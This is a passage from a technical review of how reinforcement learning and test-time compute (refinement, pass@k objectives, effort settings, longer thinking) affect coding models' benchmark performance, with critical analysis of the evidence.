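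GPT-5 at its high effort setting solved 46%, a score the much smaller ByteDance model passed within a few rounds of refinement. The study doesn't report how many tokens GPT-5 used or test it with the same procedure, so this comparison is weak evidence about which model is better.

Refinement solved more problems than independent answers did with the same amount of compute. Zhang's team attributes this to the criticism, which lets the model fix a specific fault instead of starting again. The stopping rule may also have helped. A thread ends once all eight verdicts are favorable, so refinement uses most of its tokens on problems that still seem unsolved, whereas the independent method uses the same number of threads on every problem. An experiment with the same stopping rule for both methods would separate the two effects.

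The returns from extra tokens fell quickly. Going from 60,000 to 160,000 tokens with refinement raised accuracy at a rate of about 35 points per tenfold increase in tokens. The rate dropped to about 12 points between 160,000 and 500,000 tokens, and to about 5 after that. Still, the last stage raised accuracy by six points after a single thread had stopped improving, probably because different threads tried different approaches.

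The final 61% matches the score the underlying model would get if a perfect judge chose from 16 of its single answers. Sixteen answers of about 60,000 tokens each total roughly one million tokens, so reaching 61% without a perfect judge took about eight times as many tokens. In a smaller test with eight threads and no refinement, an early version of the model solved 43% of the problems with one verdict per program and 48% with eight. A perfect judge would have reached 54%, and more verdicts from the same model can't remove errors that it makes every time.

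### Training on the whole procedure

One way to build this system is to train the model to judge programs, then to write them, and then use it in the procedure. But such a model has never practised correcting a program in response to its own criticism, and it learned to judge programs from earlier runs, not the ones it now writes. Zhang's team therefore went back to the model that had learned to judge and trained it on complete sequences of writing, judging and correcting, which they call end-to-end training.

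Every turn had its own reward. A program earned 1 if it passed the tests, and a verdict earned 1 if it was right. These rewards need separate averages, because verdicts are right much more often than programs. Suppose that 30% of programs pass and 90% of verdicts are right, with equal numbers of each. If the system compared every reward with the combined mean of 0.6, verdicts would have a positive advantage on average and programs a negative one, whatever their quality. The team's method instead compares each turn $t$ with the mean reward for that turn:

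$$A_t = r_t - \mu_t$$

With separate averages, a correct program in this example gets +0.7 and an incorrect one −0.3, while a correct verdict gets only +0.1 and an incorrect one −0.9. The model trained this way reached about 61%, compared with about 51% for the model trained with a combined average. The team tested the combined-average model only up to eight threads and eight rounds, but it was also far behind at comparable numbers of tokens.

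The gain over separate training was much smaller:

| Training | One answer | Largest budget |
|---|---|---|
| Judging, then writing | 38% | 60% |
| End-to-end | 34% | 61% |

A one-point difference, about five of the 456 problems, is too small to support the claim that end-to-end training produces a better system. If the two systems' results differed on a tenth of the problems, chance alone would often produce a gap of one or two points. Each figure also comes from a single training run, and the study doesn't report whether the two runs used the same amount of RL compute.

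The change in the gap is better evidence. End-to-end training started four points behind, caught up at around two million tokens per problem, and finished slightly ahead. It gained 27 points from the procedure, while separate training gained 22. This suggests that practice with the procedure made the model better at using it. But end-to-end training also produced worse single answers, and separate training was the better choice at any budget below about two million tokens per problem.

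The separately trained model might also have done better than the table shows. Zhang's team used an earlier checkpoint for it because the final one generated more than 100,000 tokens per answer and was too slow to run for many rounds. The study also has no score for the procedure with the model before reinforcement learning, so we can't tell how much the training increased the procedure's benefit. Ginsburg's results do let us make that comparison for Nano. Zhang's team also reports that reinforcement learning raised coverage at 256 samples, which is relevant to the separate question of whether training lets a model reach new solutions.

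### Rewarding the best of several attempts

End-to-end training gave the model the right kind of practice but kept a simple reward, which gave no credit to a first program for being easy to correct or to any turn for its effect on the final choice. Other researchers have changed the reward so that a model learns to produce a good set of attempts instead of attempts that are good on average.

Mathematically, this changes which problems matter most. If $p$ is the chance that one attempt succeeds, ordinary training tries to raise $p$. Training for pass@k tries to raise $1-(1-p)^k$, which increases with $p$ at the rate

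$$\frac{d}{dp}\left[1-(1-p)^k\right] = k(1-p)^{k-1}$$

With eight attempts, the rate is about 5.6 when $p$ is 5% and only 0.06 when $p$ is 50%. A small improvement on the harder problem is therefore worth about 90 times as much as the same improvement on the easier one. This weighting makes sense if a user will make eight attempts and can always pick out a correct one, because eight attempts will almost certainly solve the easier problem already.

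Bagirov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *The Best of N Worlds*, tested a related objective on a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model. They rewarded programs by the fraction of tests passed, and trained the model to raise the expected maximum over a set of attempts, which they call max@k. They also corrected for the fact that the programs in each update come from a slightly older version of the model. The table compares their method with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the average fraction of tests passed:

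| Training | CodeContests, one program | CodeContests, best of 128 | LiveCodeBench, one program | LiveCodeBench, best of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.7% | 71.0% | 26.6% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary, one pass through the data | 40.1% | 70.1% | 34.3% | 60.8% |
| Ordinary, four passes | 40.4% | 70.3% | 34.7% | 62.7% |
| For max@k, one pass | 37.0% | 71.8% | 33.8% | 61.6% |

After one pass, the new objective does better than ordinary training at 128 attempts on both benchmarks, but worse at one attempt. The ByteDance study found the same pattern, but the differences here are small. On LiveCodeBench, four passes of ordinary training do better than one pass of the new objective, even at 128 attempts. The model was also limited to 256 tokens per program during training, so the experiment doesn't show how the objective would work with long chains of thought.

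Another difficulty is that Bagirov's team generated just eight programs per problem in training. A contest system may generate thousands, and matching that number in training would take far too much compute. In *What should post-training optimize?*, Li, Qian and Mou (2026) propose estimating the result of many attempts from a few, by assuming that the highest rewards follow the upper end of a bell curve. Their method improved best-of-N results on instruction-following tasks, where another model gives each answer a graded score. It would be hard to use with the pass-or-fail rewards common in coding, because if all eight programs fail, every reward is 0 and there is no upper end to estimate from.

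Better coverage also helps only if the system can find the correct program. *Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) reports that, for a small Qwen model on LiveCodeBench, two practical methods of choosing a program stayed below 30% accuracy even with 32 samples. Reinforcement learning at test time, on the benchmark's own problems, then raised the model's single-sample score to 36.2%. That was higher than the original model's pass@32, which is the score it would get if a perfect judge chose from 32 of its programs. Training and test-time compute are hard to separate here because the system uses its test-time compute for training.

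### One training run for every effort setting

Most users choose an effort setting rather than run sixteen threads, and a commercial model has to work well at each setting. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model trained at all its effort settings in a single reinforcement learning run. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built SWE-2 on Kimi K3, an open model with 2.8 trillion parameters that had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning.

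Kimi K3's developers had used a more complicated method. Raschka explains that they trained nine specialist models, one for each combination of three effort levels and three kinds of task, and then distilled them into one. On simple tasks with an automatic check, a response that exceeded its token budget received a reward of −1, lower than the 0 for a wrong answer within the budget.

SWE-2 uses a gradual charge instead of a budget. At effort level $e$, the reward for a rollout is

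$$R = S - \lambda_e C$$

where $S$ is 1 for success and 0 for failure, $C$ is the cost of the rollout, and $\lambda_e$ is the penalty for each unit of cost. Low effort has a high penalty and high effort a low one. Cognition sets each penalty to the slope of Kimi K3's own curve of score against cost, at the point where that effort level sits.

The slope of the base model's success-cost curve is a sensible choice for the penalty because it prevents the model from raising its reward just by moving along that curve. Suppose that the base model's success rate rises by ten percentage points with every tenfold increase in cost. At an average of $1 per task, success rises at a rate of about 4.3 percentage points per additional dollar, and at $10, about 0.43. Penalties of 0.043 and 0.0043 per dollar therefore exactly cancel the benefit of spending slightly more at each level. To raise the reward,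 training has to improve success at a given cost or lower the cost of a given success rate. With a higher penalty, the model could raise its reward by becoming cheaper and worse, and with a lower one, by thinking longer at greater cost.

Unlike randomised clipping, this reward also penalises failed attempts for their cost. On a task that the model never solves, the cheapest failed attempt gets the highest reward. That could discourage the model from persisting on hard tasks, though it reflects the fact that users are billed for failed attempts too.

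Cognition reports that SWE-2 improved on Kimi K3 across the whole range of costs. On four coding benchmarks, its scores were 4.5 to 5.8 points higher:

| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 Main | 44.2% | 50.0% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% |

SWE-2 takes more steps at higher effort settings, averaging 53 per task on FrontierCode at medium effort, 80 at high and 98 at maximum. It also plans more, reads more of the codebase and checks its work more thoroughly. These results show that one run can successfully train several effort settings. But Cognition didn't also train separate specialists with the same data and compute, so the results don't show that a single run works better.

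Training models to reason briefly can also go too far. *Kimi K2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes "length-overfitting", in which models trained under a strict token budget keep cutting their reasoning short even when they have room for more. Its remedy, Toggle, alternates between two phases of training. In the first, which lasts a set number of iterations, correct answers to problems the model already solves often enough earn the reward only if they stay within a budget. In the second, the model can use the full length. Each problem's budget is based on the lengths of the model's own correct answers. On an earlier Kimi model, Toggle cut output by 25–30% with almost no loss in performance.

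### Practice for tasks that take hours

Long software tasks create another mismatch between training and use, because an agent may fill its context window, the amount of text it can read at once, before it finishes. *SWE-1.7* (Pan, Baronio and colleagues, 2026) describes how Cognition trained an earlier model during reinforcement learning to summarise its progress and continue from the summary, with a length penalty that the team switched on and off. SWE-1.7 scored 42.3% on FrontierCode, while the Kimi K2.7 model it started from scored 30.1%. Cognition had also improved the training data and made the run more stable, and it doesn't report how much the summaries contributed.

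Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2.1* (2026) makes the most direct claim that training increases the gains from test-time compute. SWE-2.1 also starts from Kimi K3, but its training included tasks lasting from a few minutes to many hours. Large swings in rollout length had made earlier runs unstable, so Cognition changed its algorithm to control them. On ExploitGym, a security benchmark, the new model's success rate rises linearly with the logarithm of its working time, for up to six hours. Cognition reports that the slope is much steeper than the base model's. SWE-2.1 eventually captures 44.8% of the benchmark's flags (hidden data that proves an attack succeeded), compared with 18.1% for SWE-2.

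This fits the idea that training and thinking are complements, but a steeper line is weaker evidence than it seems. If every model solves almost nothing in the first few minutes, as seems likely on tasks this hard, the model that finishes highest must have the steepest line. Training would still be more useful to someone who can wait six hours than to someone who can't. But any training that made the model better at security work could have the same effect, whether or not it included long tasks. Cognition also expanded its training data to cover more security work. Its chart compares SWE-2.1 with SWE-2, Kimi K3.1 and a DeepSeek model, but not with Kimi K3 itself. To find out whether practice on long tasks matters, Cognition would need to train a second model on the same subjects using only short tasks, then give both models six hours.

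## Does reinforcement learning reach new solutions or make known ones likelier?

Reinforcement learning (RL) could raise a model's score in two ways. The model may learn to write programs that the base model would never have written, or it may write more often what the base model already wrote once in a hundred attempts. A user who makes one attempt can't tell which has happened, but the difference matters a great deal to the four views. If RL only makes known solutions more likely, then sampling the base model enough times and testing the results with a good verifier could solve the same problems, and RL's only advantage would be that it saves compute.

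A language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so in principle the base model could write any program. But *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many correct answers are so unlikely that no realistic number of samples would include one. In practice, then, a solution is new if training has raised its probability from negligible to useful, and whether reinforcement learning reaches new solutions depends partly on how many samples count as realistic.

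### The pass@k test

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared the pass@k of models before and after RL, sampling up to 1,024 answers per problem from each. The trained model led at small k, but the base model usually overtook it somewhere in the tens or hundreds of attempts. If training had added many new solutions, the trained model should have stayed ahead as k grew.

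In one of their own training runs, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model on mathematics and tested it on 821 other problems. Over 450 steps, pass@1 rose from 10% to 28%, while pass@256 fell from 69% to 64%. The trained model's 28% on single attempts was still far below the 69% the base model could reach with 256 attempts and a perfect judge to pick out a correct answer.

Yue's team found the same pattern in code. Code is a more reliable test because a model can guess a numerical answer but can hardly guess a program that passes every test. They examined Code-R1, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 12,000 programming problems, and the 14-billion-parameter DeepCoder. In one stretch of about 50 LiveCodeBench problems, Code-R1's starting model solved 23 at least once and Code-R1 solved 20. Both solved the same 19, so after training the model solved one new problem and no longer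 solved four others.

However, neither coding comparison began with a raw base model. Code-R1 started from an instruction-tuned Qwen model, and DeepCoder from a Qwen model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs. The DeepCoder result therefore shows the effect of more RL on a model that already had some of RL's benefits. Yue and colleagues also found that fine-tuning on R1's traces raised the whole pass@k curve in mathematics. This is consistent with the large gains that NVIDIA's contest models made by imitating a stronger teacher.

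Trained models give less varied answers, which could explain some of the lost coverage. To check, Yue's team raised the trained model's sampling temperature, which makes token choices more random, until its output was as varied as the base model's. The trained model's coverage improved slightly but stayed below the base model's.

### How one curve crosses another

Suppose that a base model has a 5% chance of solving each problem in a benchmark. Training raises that chance to 50% for half of the problems and lowers it to 0.1% for the other half. The pass@k scores are then as follows:

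| Attempts | Base model | After training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 25% |
| 4 | 19% | 47% |
| 16 | 56% | 51% |
| 64 | 96% | 53% |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 61% |
| 4,096 | Nearly 100% | 99% |

The curves cross between 13 and 14 attempts. By then the trained model has solved almost all of the problems it became good at, and it makes slow progress on the rest, since a 0.1% chance per attempt gives only a 23% chance of at least one success in 256 attempts. The trained model is the better choice for someone who wants one program, but the base model is better for someone who can make 256 attempts and always recognize a correct program.

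Ordinary RL can produce this pattern because the model learns nothing from a group in which every rollout fails. If the model solves a problem 0.1% of the time, every rollout fails in about 98% of groups of 16. Training on easier problems also strengthens the approaches that work on them, which can make the unusual approach that the hard problem needs less likely.

### Longer training

Yue and colleagues left open whether more training would eventually push the trained model ahead. In 2025, Liu and colleagues at NVIDIA argued that it can, using a method called ProRL (prolonged reinforcement learning). They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for an unusually long time and periodically reset the reference copy that limits how far the model drifts. According to *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025), the evidence for wider coverage came from two-dimensional letter puzzles, on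 which the starting model did poorly.

Wu's team, which includes four of the ProRL authors, later tested the ProRL models with far more samples, using 4,096 or 8,192 per mathematics question, up to 16,384 per puzzle, and up to 2,048 for other tasks, including code. The first ProRL model and its starting model both solved 2,400 of 3,404 questions. The trained model alone solved another 36, and the starting model alone solved 163. For a second version of ProRL, the figures were 48 and 175. Chance alone would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so a ratio of about four losses to one gain is strong evidence of a net loss.

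On graph colouring, one of the puzzle tasks, ProRL raised the share of problems solved in one attempt from 12% to 96% but added no coverage, because both models solved every problem when given 2,048 attempts. On three other puzzle tasks, ProRL still solved more problems than the starting model at the largest number of samples Wu's team tried. The ProRL claim therefore holds for some tasks but not for the benchmarks as a whole. The starting model was again a model DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, and the totals mix code with puzzles, science and factual questions, so they are weak evidence about programming in particular.

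### A contest model that stayed ahead

The ByteDance contest model is the best evidence that RL can widen coverage in code. Zhang and colleagues sampled 256 programs per problem from three checkpoints, tested on the same 456 contest problems as before:

| Checkpoint | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| After supervised fine-tuning | 20% | 57–59% |
| After RL on judging programs | 26% | 57–59% |
| After RL on writing programs | 38% | 73% |

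Training a model to judge programs made correct answers more frequent but did not clearly widen coverage, as one would expect from Yue's results. Training a model to write programs made correct answers more frequent and also widened coverage. Its lead at 256 attempts was about 15 points, or roughly 70 problems. The trained model also writes longer answers, so it uses more compute per attempt, but it stayed ahead when Zhang's team compared the checkpoints at the same total number of tokens.

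Zhang and colleagues conclude that RL extended coverage beyond what the fine-tuned model could reach "at any sampling budget". They tested only up to 256 samples, so their results can't support a claim about larger budgets. In the example above, a model at 61% after 256 attempts reached 99% after 4,096, and the fine-tuned model might also have caught up with more samples.

The comparison also starts from a checkpoint that ByteDance had already fine-tuned to imitate about 6,000 solutions and 2,000 judgments of programs. Such training can narrow or widen the range of approaches a model tries. The study gives no pass@k curve for the raw base model, so RL may only have restored coverage that fine-tuning had removed. That would be the case if the raw model could reach 73% with 256 attempts. If it would have scored below 57%, fine-tuning and RL would both have widened coverage.

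Results from NVIDIA suggest that the starting checkpoint affects how much coverage RL adds. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) compares two fine-tuned models before and after RL on mathematics alone. RL raised their pass@k on LiveCodeBench, and they solved some problems that they had not solved in 128 attempts before it. The weaker model gained more coverage, perhaps because fine-tuning had left it with more to learn.

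Zhang's team suggests that RL widened coverage here because contest programming allows many different solutions and gives a clear reward. That can't be the whole explanation, since Yue's team found the opposite with programming problems. The ByteDance model was also larger, wrote much longer answers, and faced harder test problems. Any of these differences could matter, and comparing the two studies can't separate their effects.

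### Training as a choice between strategies

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, did start from a raw base model, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen3. They trained one copy on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding problems. They then sampled 1,024 programs for each of 377 problems from CodeContests, a set of contest tasks:

| Attempts | Base model | Mathematics only | Mathematics and code |
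|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.7% | 25.8% | 31.6% |
| 4 | 32.3% | 36.8% | 41.7% |
| 16 | 42.7% | 46.3% | 48.4% |
| 64 | 51.3% | 53.2% | 52.4% |
| 256 | 57.9% | 58.8% | 56.1% |
| 1,024 | 63.1% | 63.7% | 60.5% |

The model trained on code did best with few attempts and worst with many. With one attempt, it solved about as many problems as the base model did with four attempts and a perfect verifier. In this experiment, a small amount of sampling could therefore replace the RL if the verifier was very good.

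At 1,024 attempts, both kinds of training changed coverage only slightly. Mathematics-only training raised the number of solved problems from 238 to 240, which could easily be luck. Adding code brought the total to 228, with 22 of the original 238 problems lost and 12 others gained. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in eight.

Some changes are much too large to be luck. One problem is to sum the differences between all pairs of up to 100,000 numbers. Comparing every pair takes about five billion steps, but sorting the numbers first makes the sum quick to calculate. The base model solved this problem in 375 of 1,024 attempts. The model trained on mathematics and code never solved it, because all its programs were too slow. The trained model succeeded 74 times on another problem, about switching on lamps, that the base model never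 solved.

Cheng's team compared the strategies that the base model and the mathematics-only model used on 240 questions, taking 16 answers per question from each model. A language model sorted the answers by main strategy, counting a search through every case, for example, as different from a mathematical shortcut. The base model used an average of 3.24 strategies per question and the trained model 2.66. Yet 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that did not appear in the base model's 16 answers to the same question.

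On one LiveCodeBench question, training narrowed the range of methods the model used. Of the base model's 16 answers, eight used binary search, six compared pairs with nested loops, and two used another method. All 16 of the trained model's answers used binary search. On another question, all 16 of the base model's answers compared pairs directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search.

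The strategies counted in the 12.7% figure may not have been new to the model. If the base model uses a strategy in 5% of its answers, that strategy will be absent from a set of 16 answers 44% of the time. A second set of 16 answers from the base model would also contain some strategies missing from its first set, and that share would be the right figure to compare with 12.7%.

Cheng and colleagues explain their results by treating each answer as two steps. The model first selects a strategy, then carries it out. RL makes the strategies that worked on the training problems more likely, and this preference spreads to other problems that look similar to the model. In their idealised theory, long training leaves only the set $S$ of strategies that the training problems favoured most, and keeps the base model's relative preferences among them. If $M$ is the set of strategies that work on a new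 problem, and $\pi_0$ is the base model's probability of choosing a strategy from a given set, the trained model chooses a working one with probability

$$\frac{\pi_0(S \cap M)}{\pi_0(S)}$$

Reinforcement learning can raise or lower pass@16 without teaching the model a new strategy. Suppose that on some new problem the base model uses nested loops 90% of the time, hashing 8% and binary search 2%, and only binary search is fast enough. If training favoured hashing and binary search, the trained model drops the loops and uses binary search 20% of the time. If it always writes the code correctly, its pass@16 rises from 28% to 97%. If training favoured loops and hashing instead, the model drops binary search and its pass@16 falls to zero.

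This theory explains how similar training can widen coverage on one benchmark and narrow it on another. Mathematics-only training raised pass@1,024 from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle task that the base model rarely solved, but lowered it from 90% to 83% on a 2024 mathematics exam. The theory assumes a fixed list of strategies from the start, so it shows that RL could produce these results without inventing a strategy, but it can't show whether RL ever invents one.

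### When the starting model always fails

Training on problems that the starting model doesn't solve is a more direct way to look for new solutions, but it usually doesn't work with a pass-or-fail reward. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tests several methods on a graph search task that the base model never solved. The methods were designed to encourage varied attempts or give more detailed credit, but none of them worked.

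Sun's team overcame this barrier in code by giving the model partial credit. They invented a programming language based on a Flash game about sorting robots, so the model could not have seen solutions in its training data. On one family of problems, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of the problems in 128 attempts at each, and pass-or-fail training did not improve it.

The researchers then rewarded each program for the share of tests it passed. With this reward alone, training stalled after about 100 steps, and the model wrote almost no fully correct programs. When they continued from that checkpoint with the pass-or-fail reward, the model solved less than 1% of problems for about 450 steps, then abruptly improved to nearly 100%. It also solved separate test problems from the same family.

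This is the clearest evidence that RL can turn a practically unreachable solution into a reliable one. It also shows that whether a solution counts as "new" or "likelier" depends partly on the number of attempts. At 768 programs per step, the 450 steps produced about 350,000 attempts. Even a success rate of one in ten thousand would have given the model about 35 correct programs to learn from. RL probably amplified rare successes here, but they were initially too rare to appear in 128 samples, and partial credit first made them more common.

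Another way to start is to show the model a few solutions. Cai, Fang and colleagues tried this with five models on mathematics in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026). Ordinary RL lowered average pass@256 by half a point. They then ran three rounds in which a teacher model supplied reasoning for about 20 problems at the edge of the student's ability, before more RL. Average pass@256 rose to 9.8 points above the starting models. Some of the new solutions may have come from the teacher, so this doesn't show that RL found them by itself.

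### What a pass@k curve can't show

A pass@k curve measures how many problems a model solves within k attempts, but not how it solves them. Two models that solve the same number of problems may solve different ones, or use different algorithms on the same ones. The curve could therefore show no gain after reinforcement learning even if the model had discovered a much better method for problems that the base model already solved clumsily.

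A model may also be able to solve a problem that it never solved in testing. After 1,024 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on its true success rate is still 0.29%. Researchers will also tend to overestimate a model's ability on problems they selected because the model solved them. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes eight problems that one method solved at least once in 16 attempts, while the base model and the RL model solved none. The method's accuracy on them fell from 9.4% to 3.6% when the researchers drew 256 samples.

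Token limits can distort these comparisons too. Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, compared 20 RL models with their starting models on physics and mathematics. With limits of 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, 82% of the change in pass@1 came from how often the models finished within the limit. Problems that a starting model had finished and got wrong in all eight attempts added at most 2.1 points, after subtracting losses of the same kind. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the RL model had solved, and confirmed only five. Eight attempts is few, and none of the problems involved code, but the same checks would be useful for coding results.

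The prompt used to test the starting model can also exaggerate the gains from training. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that gains in coverage on mathematics appeared much larger when that prompt suppressed the model's thinking than when it let the model think.

A better test would compare a raw base model, its fine-tuned version and its RL version, with the same prompt and enough tokens to finish. It would use contest problems published after all of the training, and resample any problem that only one model solved. It would also need a much larger k. Ten thousand failures in a row would put a model's success rate on a problem below about 0.03%. But at 20,000 tokens per answer, making that many attempts at each of ByteDance's 456 problems would take about 91 billion tokens for one model.

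The RL run should be long, too. Cheng's team used about 1.6 million rollouts, less than 2% of the number in Reflection's Beam run. DeepSeek-R1-Zero would be a good model to test first, since its training began directly from a base model and was more than three times as long as Cheng's. The fresh problems could come from contests held since its release.

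## How far does longer thinking keep helping?

All four views rely on test-time compute at some point, so they all depend on how longer thinking affects performance. On current coding benchmarks, scores mostly keep rising with effort, but the later gains take far more compute than the earlier ones. A few scores fall, though chance could explain many of these drops. The best-documented drop comes largely from how the benchmark defines good code.

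### How developers control thinking length

The simplest way to control thinking time is a token cap. A system can cut off the whole response at the cap, which usually leaves no finished program to test, or it can stop only the thinking and make the model answer. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra allows the second option. Raschka explains that the software prompts the model to finish its reasoning near the chosen limit. If the model continues, the software closes the reasoning block, and the model answers from what it has worked out so far. Software can also make a model think for longer, for example by deleting the marker that ends its reasoning and adding the word "Wait".

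With an effort setting, the model ends its own thinking, and how long it thinks depends on its training. During reinforcement learning, DeepSeek gave DeepSeek-V4's maximum mode a longer context window and a milder length penalty than its high mode. The maximum mode also adds an instruction that forbids shortcuts, but Raschka points out that this instruction wouldn't have the same effect on a model without that training. NVIDIA taught Nemotron its medium setting with examples that gpt-oss-120b had written at medium effort, then used the setting in about 2.5% of Nemotron's reinforcement learning prompts.

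An effort curve therefore compares several learned behaviors, not one behavior given more or less time. This matters most for agents, which work in many steps and use tools. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (2026) reports that at higher effort, an agent can devote less of its reasoning to drawing conclusions from what it already has and more to retrieving information, interpreting results, checking its work and recovering from errors. The pattern varies a lot between tasks.

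### Why long answers look worse

A model's longest answers are often its least accurate, but this can happen even when longer thinking helps, because the model may write more on harder problems. Suppose it writes 5,000 tokens on each easy problem and solves 90% of them, and writes 50,000 on each hard problem and solves 40%. With only 5,000 tokens per problem, it might have solved 10% of the hard ones.

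Laber, Shafi and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling of Capability and Efficiency at Inference Time in Large Reasoning Models*, measured how accuracy and answer length change with difficulty. They tested five models that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on R1's outputs, using tasks whose difficulty they could set exactly, such as adding up a list of numbers or checking whether brackets match. As the lists grew from 2 items to 500, the chance of a correct answer fell roughly exponentially, while the length of correct answers grew as a power of list size. Because harder problems led to both longer correct answers and more failures, long answers and failures would go together even if the extra length always helped.

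Agarwal and colleagues tried to reduce this problem in their study of mathematics and science questions. They used only questions for which a model had produced both short and long answers, and separated the easy questions from the hard ones. Three of their models show how much the results vary:

| Model | Easy, short | Easy, long | Hard, short | Hard, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95% | 72% | 61% | 48% |
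| gpt-oss-120b | 92% | 85% | 48% | 53% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 63% | 22% | 45% |

One paper calls models like R1 "short-horizon" and models like Qwen3-32B "long-horizon", and suggests that the training algorithm explains the difference. DeepSeek trained R1 with GRPO, which has a known bias related to response length, while Qwen3's developers used a different algorithm. But the models also differ in size, data and base model, so the comparison can't isolate the algorithm's effect.

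To measure the effect of thinking time, researchers need to change the thinking-time setting and run the same problems again. Comparing a long and a short answer to the same question isn't enough, because the model may have thought longer to recover from an early mistake. In that case, stopping it sooner would have produced a wrong answer, not the short correct one.

Comparisons between models can mislead in the same way. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) reports that models writing more at their default setting tended to score slightly lower (correlation −0.35). But at high effort, the same models improved significantly on four aspects of teamwork and got worse on one.

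### Current effort curves for code

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, publishes results at every effort setting for CursorBench 4.1. Epoch AI describes the tasks as deliberately ambiguous and spread over multiple files, taken from real sessions in the editor. The table gives averages per task for two of the models:

| Effort | Claude Opus 5.5 | Tokens | Cost | GPT-5.6 Sol | Tokens | Cost |
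|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 42.7% | 19,497 | $1.43 | 23.0% | 5,206 | $0.98 |
| Medium | 50.0% | 39,736 | $2.85 | 28.7% | 10,554 | $1.97 |
| High | 54.5% | 56,162 | $3.87 | 33.2% | 16,319 | $3.00 |
| Extra high | 56.7% | 104,901 | $6.54 | 37.4% | 23,921 | $4.32 |
| Maximum | 58.1% | 213,070 | $11.88 | 40.9% | 40,466 | $7.60 |

Opus 5.5 gains about 7.7 points per doubling of tokens between low and high effort, but only about 1.9 between high and maximum. Each additional point costs about 21 cents per task in the first range and about $2.20 in the second.

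GPT-5.6 Sol shows almost no flattening, gaining about 6.2 points per doubling up to high effort and 5.9 after that. But its maximum setting uses about as many tokens as Opus 5.5's medium setting, so its developers may have set the maximum below the point where returns would shrink. Labels such as "high" represent different amounts of thinking in different models.

All 12 models in the table score higher at every step up in effort, 41 steps in total. Cursor warns that small differences may be due to chance, but such a consistent pattern would be very unlikely if higher effort had no effect. The last few points can be very expensive. Moving from extra high to maximum effort raises Claude Fable 5.2's score from 58.8% to 61.3% and its cost from $17.84 to $48.11 per task. Gemini 4 Neon scores 65.4% for $10.67 per task, so higher scores are still possible on the benchmark.

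In Cursor's table for the previous version, CursorBench 4.0, only one model scored lower at a higher effort setting. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 46.3% at medium effort and 45.6% at high. It also used slightly fewer tokens at high effort, about 385,000 compared with 398,000, so longer thinking doesn't explain the lower score.

Other benchmarks show a similar pattern. On *Argo-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on large-scale company data work, Opus 5.5 scores 32.6% at low effort, 49.6% at medium, 55.5% at high and 59.5% at extra high. On FrontierBench, a set of 74 hard tasks in a command-line environment, the earlier Opus 5 scored 25% at low effort, 39% at high, 44.4% at extra high and 43% at maximum, according to Anthropic's system card for the model. Anthropic treats the final drop as noise.

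Ord's reading of the o1 chart gives a slope of about 9 points per doubling of compute. On CursorBench, Opus 5.5 starts fairly close to that, at 7.7 points per doubling, but drops to 1.9. On FrontierBench, Opus 5 gains about 12 points per doubling of output tokens between low and high effort. Because these slopes vary so much, a single exchange rate between thinking and training is unlikely to hold for every task or along a whole curve.

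A smaller experiment suggests that effort can matter more than tools. Coding agents built the same web application 90 times from one detailed specification, under various conditions. The application worked perfectly the first time in 28% of runs at high effort and 89% at extra high effort, which cost 9% to 29% more. A browser-based testing tool raised costs by 42% to 68% without improving the functional score. One reason may be that the most common failures happened when deploying the application, and a tool for checking its pages wouldn't prevent those.

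But the runs also differed in their models, agent software and prompts. Unless these were balanced between the two effort levels, they may explain some of the drop in failures at higher effort. The result also comes from only one application, and the effect could be much larger or smaller on another.

A flat curve can also mean that the test is too easy. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) describes two software tasks on which Opus 5 got the same score at all five effort settings. It already had full marks at the default setting. On one task, the model seemed to have room to improve because it passed 29 of 31 checks, but bugs in the checks caused the two failures. On the other task, the highest setting still cost 2.3 times as much as the lowest.

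### Tasks solved at low effort and lost at high effort

Longer thinking can raise a model's average score even as the model fails some tasks it solved with less thinking. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, looked for such losses in eight models. On Terminal-Bench, an 89-task benchmark of command-line work, every model failed at least one task at its highest effort setting that it solved at its lowest. At extra high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol failed eight tasks it had solved at high effort and solved five it had failed, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

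These losses are weaker evidence of harm than they seem, because the researchers ran each agentic task only once per setting. If higher effort raised a model's chance of success from 70% to 80% on each of 100 tasks, one run at each setting would still show about 14 losses and 24 gains. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as eight to five would occur more than half the time. On another benchmark, where the researchers ran each task four times, losses occurred at about the rate expected from chance.

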